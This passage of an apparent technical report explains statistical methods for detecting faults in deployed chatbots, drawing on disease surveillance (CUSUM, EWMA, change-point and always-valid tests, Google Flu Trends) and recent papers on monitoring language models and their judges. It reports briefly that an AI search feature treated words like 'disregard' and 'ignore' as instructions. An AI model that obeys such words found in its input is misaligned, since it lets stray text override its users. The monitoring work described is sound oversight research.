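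A gradual failure may never raise an alarm. Suppose flagged outputs start at 200 a day and grow by 1% a day, doubling in ten weeks. C2's window is centered six days before today, so its mean is always about 6% below today's count. At 200 a day, today's count exceeds the mean by 12, or 0.8 standard deviations if outputs are independent. At 400 a day, the excess is 23, or 1.2 standard deviations. C3 may give an occasional alarm when chance adds to the excess, but that alarm would probably look like any other false alarm.

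A longer gap helps. If the seven-day window ends 28 days before today, the same failure reaches three standard deviations after about 20 days, when the count is about 244. But a longer gap also leaves time for more legitimate change, such as growth in traffic or a shift in tasks, so an operator should use it with standardized rates rather than raw counts. Duchemin and colleagues leave out the latest 26 weeks to keep an emerging outbreak out of the baseline, but an AI model may not be in service for longer than that.

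An operator can also use a fixed reference period, such as the first few weeks after a release in which reviewers checked the outputs and found them acceptable. Comparing each later week with the rate from that period, adjusted for weekday and task mix, makes a slow rise visible. The reference will become outdated as users and tasks change, and the operator has to decide when to replace it. The operator should review the outputs again before replacing it, because resetting the reference every month without a review turns it into another moving baseline.

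## How should a baseline treat launches, outages, holidays and news?

A regression can learn weekly and yearly cycles because they repeat on a schedule, but launches, outages and news stories don't, and most holidays come only once a year. A forecast that leaves such events out can be badly wrong. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* compared flu searches with a forecast from a seasonal model. The forecast was inaccurate in six weeks, including the week when flu searches peaked, and some of the unexpected searching coincided with rising interest in COVID-19. An AI operator can also make the opposite mistake of adjusting the baseline for an event that caused a failure.

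### Event terms

The usual way to include an event is to add an indicator, a variable that equals 1 on the day of the event and 0 on all other days:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + b₀ + weekday term + γ × indicator

On the day of the event, the model multiplies the expected rate by exp(γ). The invented holiday at the start of this report had 1,800 flagged conversations, compared with 1,200 expected at the usual rate. Suppose that on the last four holidays of the same kind the rate was 0.29%, 0.31%, 0.28% and 0.32%. The average is 0.30%, or 1.5 times the usual 0.20%, so γ is log 1.5, about 0.41. This raises the expected count to 1,800, so the day no longer looks unusual.

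The analyst has to estimate γ from earlier holidays. If γ is estimated from the day under test, the fitted value will make the expected count equal the observed one, and that day can never raise an alarm. Fitting a day to itself is useful only for cleaning up past data, for example to stop an outage from distorting the baseline. Suppose a seven-day window contains six days with 200 flagged outputs each and one outage day with none. The mean falls to 171 and the standard deviation rises to 76, so the C1 rule would not raise an alarm until the count reached about 398, nearly twice the normal level.

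An outage reduces exposure that day, but the offset already accounts for this. Usage may rebound the next day as people catch up on work they had put off, much as clinics fill with patients after a closure, and the traffic forecast needs a separate term for that rebound.

Many effects fade over several days. A decaying term describes this with one more number, δ, between zero and one:

effect k days after the event = γ × δᵏ

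With γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, a launch raises traffic by 49% on the first day, 22% on the second, 11% on the third and 5% on the fourth.

Most operators will have few earlier events to learn from. If three launches raised traffic by 20%, 40% and 60%, the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 20 points. The uncertainty about a fourth launch combines the variation between launches with the error in the average, which gives a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 23 points. A range of two of these standard deviations either side of the average runs from a 6% fall to an 86% rise, and with only three launches even that is probably too narrow. The earlier launches also have to resemble the next one, because traffic after a minor update is a poor guide to traffic after the release of a free video generator.

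### Intervention analysis and comparison series

Operators often want to know afterward how much an event changed a series. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao set out a method for this, intervention analysis, in 1975. The analyst chooses a shape for the effect and estimates its size:

effect today = δ × effect yesterday + ω × indicator today

If the indicator is 1 on a single day, the effect is ω that day, δω the next and δ²ω the day after, which is the decaying term again. If the indicator becomes 1 and stays there, as after a permanent change to the system, the effect builds toward ω/(1 − δ). With ω = 0.10 and δ = 0.5, this lasting effect is 0.10 on the first day, 0.15 on the second and 0.175 on the third, and it levels off at 0.20.

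Intervention analysis also accounts for correlation between neighboring days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the average of a long run of days has about three times the variance it would have if the days were independent. An analyst who ignored this correlation would mistake many ordinary fluctuations for effects.

Even so, a comparison of before and after cannot separate the event from anything else that happened at the same time. For that, the analyst needs a second series that the event did not touch. A Bayesian structural time-series model combines the two:

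flagged rate = trend + seasonal part + β × comparison series + noise

The analyst fits the model to the period before the event, then runs it forward using the comparison series' actual values to forecast what would have happened without the event. The gap between the forecast and the observed values is the estimated effect. The model is Bayesian in that it represents uncertainty as a large set of plausible forecasts, which spread further apart over time because the trend could have changed.

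Suppose a company updates its mobile app but not its website. Before the update, the flagged rate was 0.20% in the app and 0.16% on the website, and the two rose and fell together. Afterward the app's rate is 0.30%, but exams have also started, and the website's rate has risen to 0.20%. The app's rate used to be 1.25 times the website's, so the forecast for the app without the update is 0.25%. The update therefore accounts for 0.05 of the 0.10 percentage point rise.

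This works only if the update did not affect the website. If people who dislike the new app take their hardest questions to the website, the website's rate rises too, and the forecast hides part of the fault.

### Why a launch term can hide a failure

Holidays change who uses a chatbot and what they ask. A launch does that too, but it also changes the software, so it can cause the failure the operator is looking for.

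In this example, a chatbot normally has 1,000,000 conversations a day and a flagged rate of 0.20%. On the day a new model comes out, 4,500 of 1,500,000 conversations are flagged, a rate of 0.30%. Three earlier launches raised the rate by an average of 40%, in part because two of those models had faults in their first days. The table shows three possible baselines, assuming the variance is four times the Poisson value.

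| Where the launch term goes | Expected flagged | Excess | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the traffic forecast | 3,000 | 1,500 | 13.7 |
| In the failure-rate model, estimated from earlier launches | 4,200 | 300 | 2.3 |
| In the failure-rate model, estimated from this launch | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |

The middle option treats the faults of past launches as a normal part of launching, so a new fault of similar size counts as expected. It is more tempting than the last option because it has the same form as the holiday term. Few analysts would choose the last option, which fits the baseline for a day to that day's own data.

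It is safer to put the launch term in the traffic forecast but not in the failure-rate model. Both models can include a holiday term, as long as nobody changed the software on the past holidays used to estimate it.

Leaving the launch out of the failure-rate model will cause some false alarms. The extra 1,500 flagged conversations might come entirely from newcomers who ask harder questions, not from a fault in the new model. Standardizing by type of task would remove only part of that effect.

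### Staged rollouts as controls

Companies often release a new version to some of their users first. If they choose those users at random, the rest form a control group for comparing the two versions. Suppose the company in the example keeps a random 10% of users on the old model. It can then use the old model's numbers to tell the two explanations apart, because the new model's numbers would be the same under either one.

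| Model | Conversations | Flagged if the new model is at fault | Flagged if the audience changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,350,000 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| Old | 150,000 | 300 | 450 |

The gap of 150 in the old model's count is more than four standard deviations, even with the variance at four times the Poisson value, so one day of data is enough to tell the explanations apart.

The random assignment has to include people who join on launch day. If every newcomer gets the new model, the control group consists only of established users, and the comparison again mixes the effect of the model with differences between users. The same happens if users can choose the new model, because enthusiasts will switch first. If a company has promised newcomers the new model, it can still compare the two versions among established users.

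The versions should also be compared over the same hours. Suppose the new version gets 10% of traffic in the morning and 90% in the evening, both halves of the day are equally busy, and both versions have a flagged rate of 0.1% in the morning and 0.3% in the evening. Over the whole day, the new version's rate is 0.28% and the old version's is 0.12%, although they perform identically. Comparing the versions hour by hour and then averaging the differences correctly gives a difference of zero.

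Assigning users to versions is usually better than assigning conversations. If someone gets a bad answer and starts again, conversation-level assignment may send the second attempt to the other version, adding to that version's traffic. It also makes it harder to see whether a version drives people away. But users who know they have a new model may watch it more closely and complain more, so the operator should run the same classifier on both groups' outputs and not rely on complaints alone.

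### A World Cup with one month of baseline

Sometimes an event happens before there is enough history to estimate a baseline. Muscatello, Churches and colleagues (2005), in *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*, describe how the New South Wales health department prepared for the Rugby World Cup, which ran from October 10 to November 22, 2003. Around the time of the tournament, Australia had about 60,000 more short-term overseas visitors than in the same period a year earlier. The department set up daily monitoring of 12 emergency departments in and around Sydney, but its baseline began only on September 1.

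The researchers therefore could not estimate seasonal patterns or the effect of an event such as a World Cup. They used the count from the same weekday a week earlier as the expected count and kept a running total of the differences, which grew when counts rose steadily and was never allowed to fall below zero. They then scaled the total by each illness's usual level and variability and chose an alarm threshold by testing on many series.

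From October 29 to the end of the tournament, the system produced 21 signals, fewer than one a day, although it covered up to 390 combinations of illness and hospital. An epidemiologist checked signals against an older hospital database to see whether the season explained them, and found none that needed action. This was consistent with evidence from other sources.

However, the system missed two outbreaks. A larger-than-usual seasonal rise in diarrhea among children had peaked before the tournament began, and whooping cough was already spreading across the state. Both had started before the baseline was long enough to show normal levels. An AI operator who switches on monitoring on launch day runs the same risk, since any fault present from the first hour becomes part of the baseline. Running the classifier over stored outputs from the previous model would supply the missing history.

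Last week's count is a convenient baseline when there is no other, but unusual events last week distort it. A week after an outage, the unusually low count becomes the expected one, so an ordinary day looks like a rise.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a surveillance system that treated a change in behavior as a change in disease, although researchers dispute how much of its error came from news coverage. From 2008, it used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) explains that the system used each query's share of all searches, which corrected for growth in total use. Engineers started with about 50 million queries and kept a small set whose past frequency best matched the CDC's figures.

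Google Flu Trends first underestimated flu, then overestimated it. Olson, Konty and colleagues found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013) that the original model picked up only about 3% of the excess illness in the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. Google revised the model that fall. In the 2012–13 season, the revised model put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and overestimated its total size by a factor of 2.7. For the week of January 13, 2013, it estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while CDC reported 4.52%. But its estimates rose and fell closely with CDC's figures through the season, so checking only the correlation would have suggested that the system was working.

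Butler (2013), in *When Google got flu wrong*, reported that several researchers suspected heavy news coverage had distorted Google's flu estimates in the 2012–13 season, including coverage of New York State's declaration of a public health emergency. Google's engineers reached the same view. Copeland and colleagues had known since 2008 that news could distort their data, because searches for one of the model's queries rose immediately after *The New York Times* printed it. Their detector removed sudden spikes, most of which lasted three to seven days, but it was not designed for the 2012–13 surge, which lasted all season.

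To fix this, they reduced the weight of flu queries when a separate measure of news coverage was high, and used a regression method that gave each query its own coefficient. In their tests on the worst week, the new regression gave 5.82% and a Bayesian structural time-series model gave 6.27%. Both were much closer to CDC's 4.52%, but still too high.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, called the evidence for the media explanation tenuous. They thought it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic. The estimates were also too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, long before that winter. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% above the CDC's.

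*The Parable of Google Flu* partly blamed Google Flu Trends' overestimates on changes to Google's own search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches in 2011 and to show possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever in 2012, and both changes could lead people to search more for flu. The article also criticized Google for leaving past CDC reports out of the model, since they would have shown that its estimates were persistently too high. After Google updated the model, its estimates were still above the CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks. In response to the criticism, a Google spokeswoman referred Live Science to a blog post that described the improvements as "an iterative process", according to *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

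The two explanations are compatible. News coverage may well have worsened the overestimate at the 2012–13 peak, but it can hardly explain the overestimates of the year before. Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the remedy has a weakness similar to the launch problem. A severe epidemic causes heavy news coverage, so a model that discounts searches whenever coverage is heavy may discount the epidemic too.

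Google ended Flu Trends in 2015. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that its errors were smaller than critics had reported. CDC's first figures are incomplete and change for weeks, so they compared both those figures and Google's estimates with CDC's final figures. Even without 2012–13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures. But when they corrected each week's Google estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

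This result is useful for AI operators who depend on complaints, because complaints, like searches, respond to the news and to the product's design. A company that enlarges its "thumbs down" button will get more reports about the same answers. If reviewers judge a small random sample of outputs every week, the operator can use their findings to correct the complaint-based estimate before it drifts far, as the flu researchers used CDC's figures to correct search-based estimates.

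### When the failure is the news

A news story about an AI fault can change every factor that determines the count of flagged outputs. Exposure rises because curious people try the system. Many of them enter the prompt that failed, so failures per conversation rise even though the system has not changed. Users who would have ignored a bad answer before the story may now recognize and report it.

Google released AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and screenshots of absurd answers soon spread on social media. One showed an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, that practically nobody had asked that question before the screenshots went viral, and that readers could confirm this in its public search statistics. It also reported nonsensical new searches that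 seemed intended to produce errors. Many of the screenshots were fake, so some complaints were about answers the system never gave. Google had an interest in making the fault look rare, and it didn't report how many of these searches there were.

Coverage can also change the answers. After another AI Overview recommended glue for pizza, The Verge reported that the same advice later appeared again, citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake (Fortune, 2024). Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, but no AI Overview appeared. For a system that draws on current web pages, the news can therefore change the true failure rate, and a term that attributes the whole increase to publicity would hide that change.

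Reporters and users tested AI Overviews again in May 2026, after people noticed that it treated a search for "disregard" as an instruction. Futurism got similar replies to "cancel" and "ignore", and one angry post about the problem received more than 200,000 likes. Futurism gave no figures for the extra searches, so nobody outside Google can tell how many searches for those words came from people checking the story.

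The choice of denominator can remove some of the effect of publicity. Google reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. If 10,000 people copy the same question, it counts once. This keeps publicity from inflating the figure, but it also hides how many people saw the answer. The figure covers only harmful, obscene or similar content, so it doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong.

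Suppose a news story leads people to try the same failing prompt in 50,000 extra conversations, and a classifier flags 80% of them. A chatbot that normally has 2,000 flagged conversations among 1,000,000 now has 42,000 among 1,050,000, so its flagged rate rises from 0.20% to 4%. If the operator separates out the conversations that contain the prompt, the rate for the rest is still 0.20%, so there is no sign that the fault has spread to other requests. The conversations with the prompt are worth charting too, because the share flagged should drop well below 80% if engineers fix the fault.

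Matching prompts by exact wording will miss the variations people invent. Rerunning a stored sample of prompts from before the story avoids this problem, because nobody wrote them with the fault in mind. If the system fails on them more often than it did the week before, publicity cannot be the cause, unless the system now retrieves the news coverage, as with the pizza answer.

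## How do time-series methods tell a lasting change from noise?

A baseline that allows for cycles and events gives an expected count for each day. The simplest test checks each day separately and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected one. This test can miss a small fault for weeks. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), which describes a software package for disease surveillance, notes that an outbreak can begin with several weeks of slightly high counts, none high enough to trigger an alarm.

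Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and 0.20% of them, about 20, are flagged. If conversations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 4.5, and an alarm requires 34 flagged conversations in one day. An update then raises the rate to 0.25%, or 25 a day. The chance of 34 or more on any one day is 5%, so the average wait for an alarm is 20 days.

The evidence builds up much faster than that. Ten days with the fault produce about 250 flagged conversations instead of 200, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. But nobody knows in advance when a fault will start, so nobody knows which ten days to add together.

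### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, solves this by adding up evidence from day to day and discarding it when it points the other way. The operator chooses two rates: the normal rate p₀, and p₁, the lowest rate that would be unacceptable. On a day with n conversations, x of them flagged, the probability of the data under a rate p is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Dividing the probability under p₁ by the one under p₀ and taking the logarithm gives the day's score:

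score = x ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The score is positive if the day's data fit the higher rate better. The chart adds the scores but never falls below zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + score)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum S exceeds a threshold h. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that S resets at zero because a long run of good results would otherwise delay the detection of a later deterioration.

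With p₀ = 0.20% and p₁ = 0.25%, each flagged conversation adds 0.2231 to the score and each unflagged one subtracts 0.0005. On a day with 10,000 conversations, the day's score is zero at 22.4 flagged conversations. It averages −0.54 at the normal rate and +0.58 at the higher one. The formula includes n, so changes in exposure need no separate correction. On a Saturday with 6,000 conversations, the day's score is zero at 13.4 flagged conversations.

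In the table, the fault begins on day 3 and the threshold is 4.1.

| Day | Flagged | Standard deviations above 20 | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −0.4 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 29 | 2.0 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.54 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.0 | −0.54 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 3.26 |
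| 9 | 25 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 27 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 4.86, alarm |

The alarm comes on the eighth day of the fault, although no single day was more than two standard deviations above the baseline. The last day the chart was at zero also roughly marks when the fault began.

The same chart can run on a regression baseline. If R is the smallest unacceptable increase, such as 1.25 for a rise of a quarter, the score for counts is approximately

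score = x ln R − (R − 1) × expected count

The expected count can include an offset, weekday terms and seasonal terms. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* applies a chart of this kind to weekly reports of one type of salmonella in Germany, using a negative binomial distribution to allow for overdispersion. The chart was set to detect a doubling, and a threshold of 4 kept the chance of a false alarm within a year below 10%. The software can re-estimate the size of the increase every week, but the paper recommends a sensible fixed value, which takes much less computing and still works reasonably well when the true increase is different.

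### Average run length

Average run length is the average number of days until an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a fault begins. The table compares the two rules in the example, with the CUSUM threshold set so that both raise a false alarm about once every 370 days. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Rate after the change | Flagged per day | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM tuned to 0.25% |
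|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% (no fault) | 20 | 370 days | 370 days |
| 0.22% | 22 | 95 days | 35 days |
| 0.25% | 25 | 20 days | 7–8 days |
| 0.30% | 30 | 4 days | 3 days |
| 0.40% | 40 | 1.2 days | 1.4 days |

The CUSUM's advantage is largest for small changes and disappears when the rate doubles.

The CUSUM is also more sensitive than the one-day rule to errors in the baseline, because it adds up the same error every day. If the normal rate were really 0.21%, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 95 days and the one-day rule about every 180. An error of that size is easy to make. Twenty days of data contain about 400 flagged conversations, so the baseline has a standard error of 5%.

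Overdispersion is a bigger problem. If the variance is four times the Poisson value, the same CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 20 days. The operator can divide each score by the dispersion factor and reset the threshold, but the CUSUM then takes about three weeks to detect a rise to 0.25%. A one-day rule with as few false alarms would take about six weeks.

Run lengths vary widely, so about 8% of one-day charts with an average run length of 370 days raise a false alarm in the first month. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, argue that the skewed distribution of run lengths makes it hard for clinicians to choose a suitable average. They instead set the threshold from the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. They simulated 100,000 sequences of patients without any deterioration, recorded the highest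 point of each chart, and chose the value that only 5% (or 1%, or less) of those highest points exceeded.

In their simulations of hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year, most CUSUM charts had little chance of detecting a real deterioration within the year. At the smallest hospitals, most runs ended without an alarm. With a failure rate of 1.25%, even 105 patients produce only one or two failures. An AI segment has the same problem if it is expected to produce so few flagged outputs over the whole monitoring period.

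For a new model with little history, an operator can chart ranks instead of counts. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) converts each observation to a normal score based on its rank among those seen so far. A new observation can't score above 3, however extreme it is, until there are at least 370 before it. A CUSUM of the same scores can cross its threshold with as few as seven earlier observations, because it combines several moderately high scores.

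### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the daily excess, which is the flagged count minus the expected one:

smoothed excess today = λ × today's excess + (1 − λ) × smoothed excess yesterday

With λ = 0.2, today counts for 20%, yesterday for 16% and the day before for 12.8%. If days are independent with standard deviation σ, the smoothed excess has a standard deviation of σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), or σ/3 here. For the chatbot, that is 1.5 flagged conversations, so a limit of three standard deviations is about 4.5. The fault adds five flagged conversations a day, which raises the smoothed excess to an average of 1.0 after one day, 3.4 after five and the limit after about ten. Random variation often triggers the alarm several days earlier.

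A smaller λ gives past data more weight, which helps the chart detect small lasting changes but slows its response to large ones. With λ = 1, the chart is the same as the one-day rule.

The EWMA is easier to read than a CUSUM, whose values, as Hubig and colleagues note, have no direct interpretation. The operator can estimate the current rate by smoothing the flagged count and the number of conversations separately, then dividing the first by the second. The EWMA's drawback is that the chart may be well below zero when a fault begins and must first climb back.

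### When today depends on yesterday

These charts assume that the days are independent once the baseline has been subtracted. Zareie and colleagues warn that this is often untrue of disease data. It may also be untrue of AI data, for example when a viral prompt brings in the same kind of request for several days. A CUSUM adds up such runs of high days and raises false alarms.

ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) describe this dependence. The autoregressive part makes today's value depend on earlier values, and the moving-average part makes it depend on earlier forecast errors. The integrated part replaces the series by its day-to-day changes. The simplest autoregressive model is

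today's excess = φ × yesterday's excess + new noise

The operator fits a time-series model to a period without faults, forecasts each day from the days before it, and charts the residual, which is the actual value minus the forecast. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the usual thresholds apply.

ARIMA assumes roughly normal noise, which suits large counts but not small ones. Versions for counts use a Poisson or negative binomial distribution and make today's expected count depend on yesterday's count. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* offers a chart that can treat this dependence as the sign of an outbreak, rather than as part of the baseline, because infected people infect others.

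Charting residuals makes a lasting fault harder to detect, because the model forecasts part of it. If φ is 0.5 and a fault adds five flagged conversations a day, the average residual is 5 on the first day but only 2.5 after that. In the chatbot example, this would roughly double the CUSUM's delay, to about 16 days. With differencing, which uses yesterday's count as the forecast, the average residual is 5 on the first day and zero after that, however long the fault lasts. It is therefore better to remove known causes of dependence first, by adding weekday terms or separating out the viral prompt, and use ARIMA only for what remains.

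### Dating changes and estimating hidden states

CUSUM and EWMA charts run as the data arrive. After an incident, engineers may instead want to search a whole series for the dates on which it changed. PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, finds the set of change dates with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of the misfit within each stretch + penalty × number of changes

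The misfit of a stretch is usually −2 times its log-likelihood under one constant rate. Every added change reduces the total misfit, so without a penalty on each change the method would split the series into single days. PELT searches long series quickly and still finds the best solution, because it discards dates that can no longer be the latest change in that solution.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot has 60 normal days before the fault and every count equals its average. A common penalty is twice the natural logarithm of the number of days. After five days of the fault, adding a change reduces the misfit by 5.3, less than the penalty of 8.3, so PELT finds no change. After ten days, the reduction is 9.8 and the penalty is 8.5, so PELT finds the change and dates it correctly.

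PELT in this form assumes that the rate is constant between changes and that days are independent. It therefore represents a gradual drift as a series of steps, and with overdispersed data it detects false changes unless the operator raises the penalty. Researchers have also applied PELT to databases of public AI incidents.

A hidden-state (or hidden Markov) model assumes that the system switches between a few states, such as normal and degraded, each with its own rate. The model estimates the probability of each unobserved state from the counts and the daily chance of switching. For example, faults might begin on 1% of normal days and end on 10% of degraded days, so they last ten days on average. Each day, the model first adjusts the probability of the degraded state to allow for a switch, then multiplies the odds of that state by how many times more likely the day's count is under the degraded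 rate than under the normal rate. For the counts in the CUSUM table, these switching chances give a probability of the degraded state that rises from 3% on day 2 to 25% on day 5 and 72% on day 10.

This probability is easier to act on than a chart value, but it depends on the switching rates, which are hard to estimate for a service that has had only two or three faults. The model also assumes that a fault is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has lasted. If the software estimates the states from the data without a good baseline, the "degraded" state may correspond to weekends instead of faults.

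### Breaks, drifts and spikes

The one-day rule is enough for a sudden large break. If the chatbot's rate doubles, it raises an alarm on the first or second day. A CUSUM is better for a small break, and PELT can then help find the date of the break and match it to a software release.

Detecting a slow drift requires a fixed baseline and either a CUSUM or an EWMA with a small λ. The earlier failure, which grew by 1% a day from 200 flagged outputs, seldom triggered the C2 rule. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 200, tuned to detect a 10% rise, would cross a threshold of 4.1 after about 11 days, when the count is about 223. With a moving baseline, the CUSUM would lose most of this advantage.

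The one-day rule is the best of the three for catching a temporary spike. If the chatbot's rate doubles for only one day, the rule has an 85% chance of raising an alarm. A CUSUM that starts the day at zero has about a 46% chance, and the EWMA will probably miss the spike. The operator can run the one-day rule and a CUSUM together, but this can produce up to twice as many false alarms.

After a big spike, a CUSUM also takes a long time to come down. A single day with 60 flagged conversations raises it to 8.4, and it then takes about eight days at the normal rate to fall below 4.1. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) proposes capping the chart's value for this reason, and keeping the alarm on until the chart drops back below the threshold. In its example, the chart with a ceiling signaled from time 33 to time 66, while one without a ceiling kept signaling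 until time 86. A chart that restarted from zero after each alarm gave four separate signals.

A hidden-state model suits spikes that recur, such as those from a fault that appears whenever the servers are busy, because each episode adds data for estimating the anomaly rate in the degraded state.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single look at the data. Repeating the test after every new observation makes a false alarm more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common practice for monitoring language model judges, which is to rerun a z-test on a rolling window at each observation. This raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

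An always-valid test keeps its false-alarm probability within a chosen limit, α, no matter how often the operator checks the results. One such test multiplies the daily likelihood ratios, which are the exponentials of the CUSUM scores, without ever resetting the product. If the rate is still p₀, each ratio averages 1, so the product does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the product reaches 20, which corresponds to a sum of scores of about 3.0.

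The guarantee covers the whole life of the system, whereas a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. But without the reset, normal days lower the sum and delay a later alarm. In the chatbot example, the sum is about −32 after 60 normal days, and a fault that raises the rate to 0.25% would then need about 60 days to trigger an alarm. Methods called e-detectors start a new test every day and combine the tests. Like a CUSUM, they limit how often false alarms occur, but they don't provide the lifetime guarantee.

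Always-valid tests work particularly well for comparing two versions that run at the same time, because the comparison has a definite start. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed one for staged rollouts of software to randomly chosen users. If the new version gets 10% of conversations and both versions fail equally often, each flagged conversation has a 10% chance of coming from the new one, regardless of the time of day or outside events. The test therefore needs only the order in which flagged conversations arrive and the version each came from, not the total number of conversations. It assumes that outside events multiply both versions' failure rates by the same factor.

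These tests cannot correct a wrong model of normal variation. If one user produces ten flagged conversations, or the baseline ignores how Mondays differ from other days, the likelihood ratios no longer average one and the guarantee on false alarms fails.

### Sequential methods for language models

Several papers from 2026 propose such methods for deployed language models, but there is little evidence so far from real users' conversations. Xie argues that an alarm should also suspend any accuracy guarantees calculated before the change until the operator has recalibrated them, but reports no experiment. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's responses before release and measuring how far later responses move from it. One such measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes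 in each response type's share. In the earlier example of three failure types, the doubling of garbled replies moved the shares from 50/30/20 to about 42/25/33, a distance of 13 points. The operator would still need a rule such as a CUSUM to decide whether a distance is unusual.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that works within a single task. After each step, a verifier scores the model's work so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence of failure reaches 1/α. This can stop one bad answer but does not track changes in the failure rate. The guarantee is also weaker in practice because the likelihood ratio has to be estimated from past examples.

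*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of human labels. Its method has a model label many outputs, uses a small human-labeled sample to correct that model's average error, and calculates an always-valid lower bound on the failure rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the normal rate by more than a set tolerance. Because the failure rate is averaged over the whole period since monitoring began, the method reacts slowly to late changes. After 90 days at 0.20%, a rise to 0.25% would take 60 days to bring the average to 0.22%. The language-model experiment used a simulated stream to which the researchers added harder prompts.

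The judge may also change when its supplier updates it, which can create a false trend. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of 200 human-labeled answers and has the current judge rescore one after every five new items. Only a change in the judge can alter these scores, so an alarm on them points to the judge rather than the monitored system.

When Li replaced the judge with a newer model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the system, but Li acknowledges that this was partly because the new judge was more lenient and the quality monitor checked only for falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, and the method attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. It detected real declines in quality in 41 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 56 of 60 on the second.

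Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM. With its false alarms under control, it detected the more lenient judge in 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second, compared with 97% and 83% for the always-valid test. This single comparison used a threshold calibrated on 60 streams, so it does not show that CUSUM charts are generally worse. All of Li's streams were 1,200 items long and came from public datasets.

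So far, outsiders have run the tests on live services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. They requested the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its reply and compared the averages over time. They found 37 suspected changes, 36 of them at six of the ten providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, with 2.2 changes per service per year. The method works only on services that reveal these probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter did.

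A company that builds on another company's model could run such a probe alongside its own CUSUM chart of flagged outputs. If both change in the same week, the supplier's model is the first thing to check.

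## How can a cluster be found when its location and content are unknown?

A CUSUM chart tracks only the series someone chose for it. If a fault affects traffic that nobody charts, or produces a kind of bad answer that no classifier is built to detect, the chart will stay flat. An operator can still find such a fault by searching first through known segments and then through the outputs themselves.

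### Known segments

The simplest search runs the same test on every segment the operator can name. Each language, product, server type and model version gets its own expected count and its own alarm. Small segments have little history, so fitting one model to all segments together helps. Duchemin and colleagues pooled companies in this way to monitor sick leave, and also tested their model on simulated data from 50 sites. They set the chance of a false alarm at 2.5% per site per week. In the scenario they studied most closely, the pooled model stayed near that figure, while the flexible Farrington algorithm raised false alarms about 17% of the time. Both methods caught only about half of the outbreaks that were three standard deviations in size, and the pooled model needed outbreaks of about eight standard deviations to catch nearly all of them.

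With 400 segments, a 2.5% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms a week, so the threshold has to allow for the number of tests. A fault can also span more than one segment. In this invented example, eight versions of a mobile app each handle 10,000 conversations, and usually 0.20% of them, or 20 per version, are flagged.

| App version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
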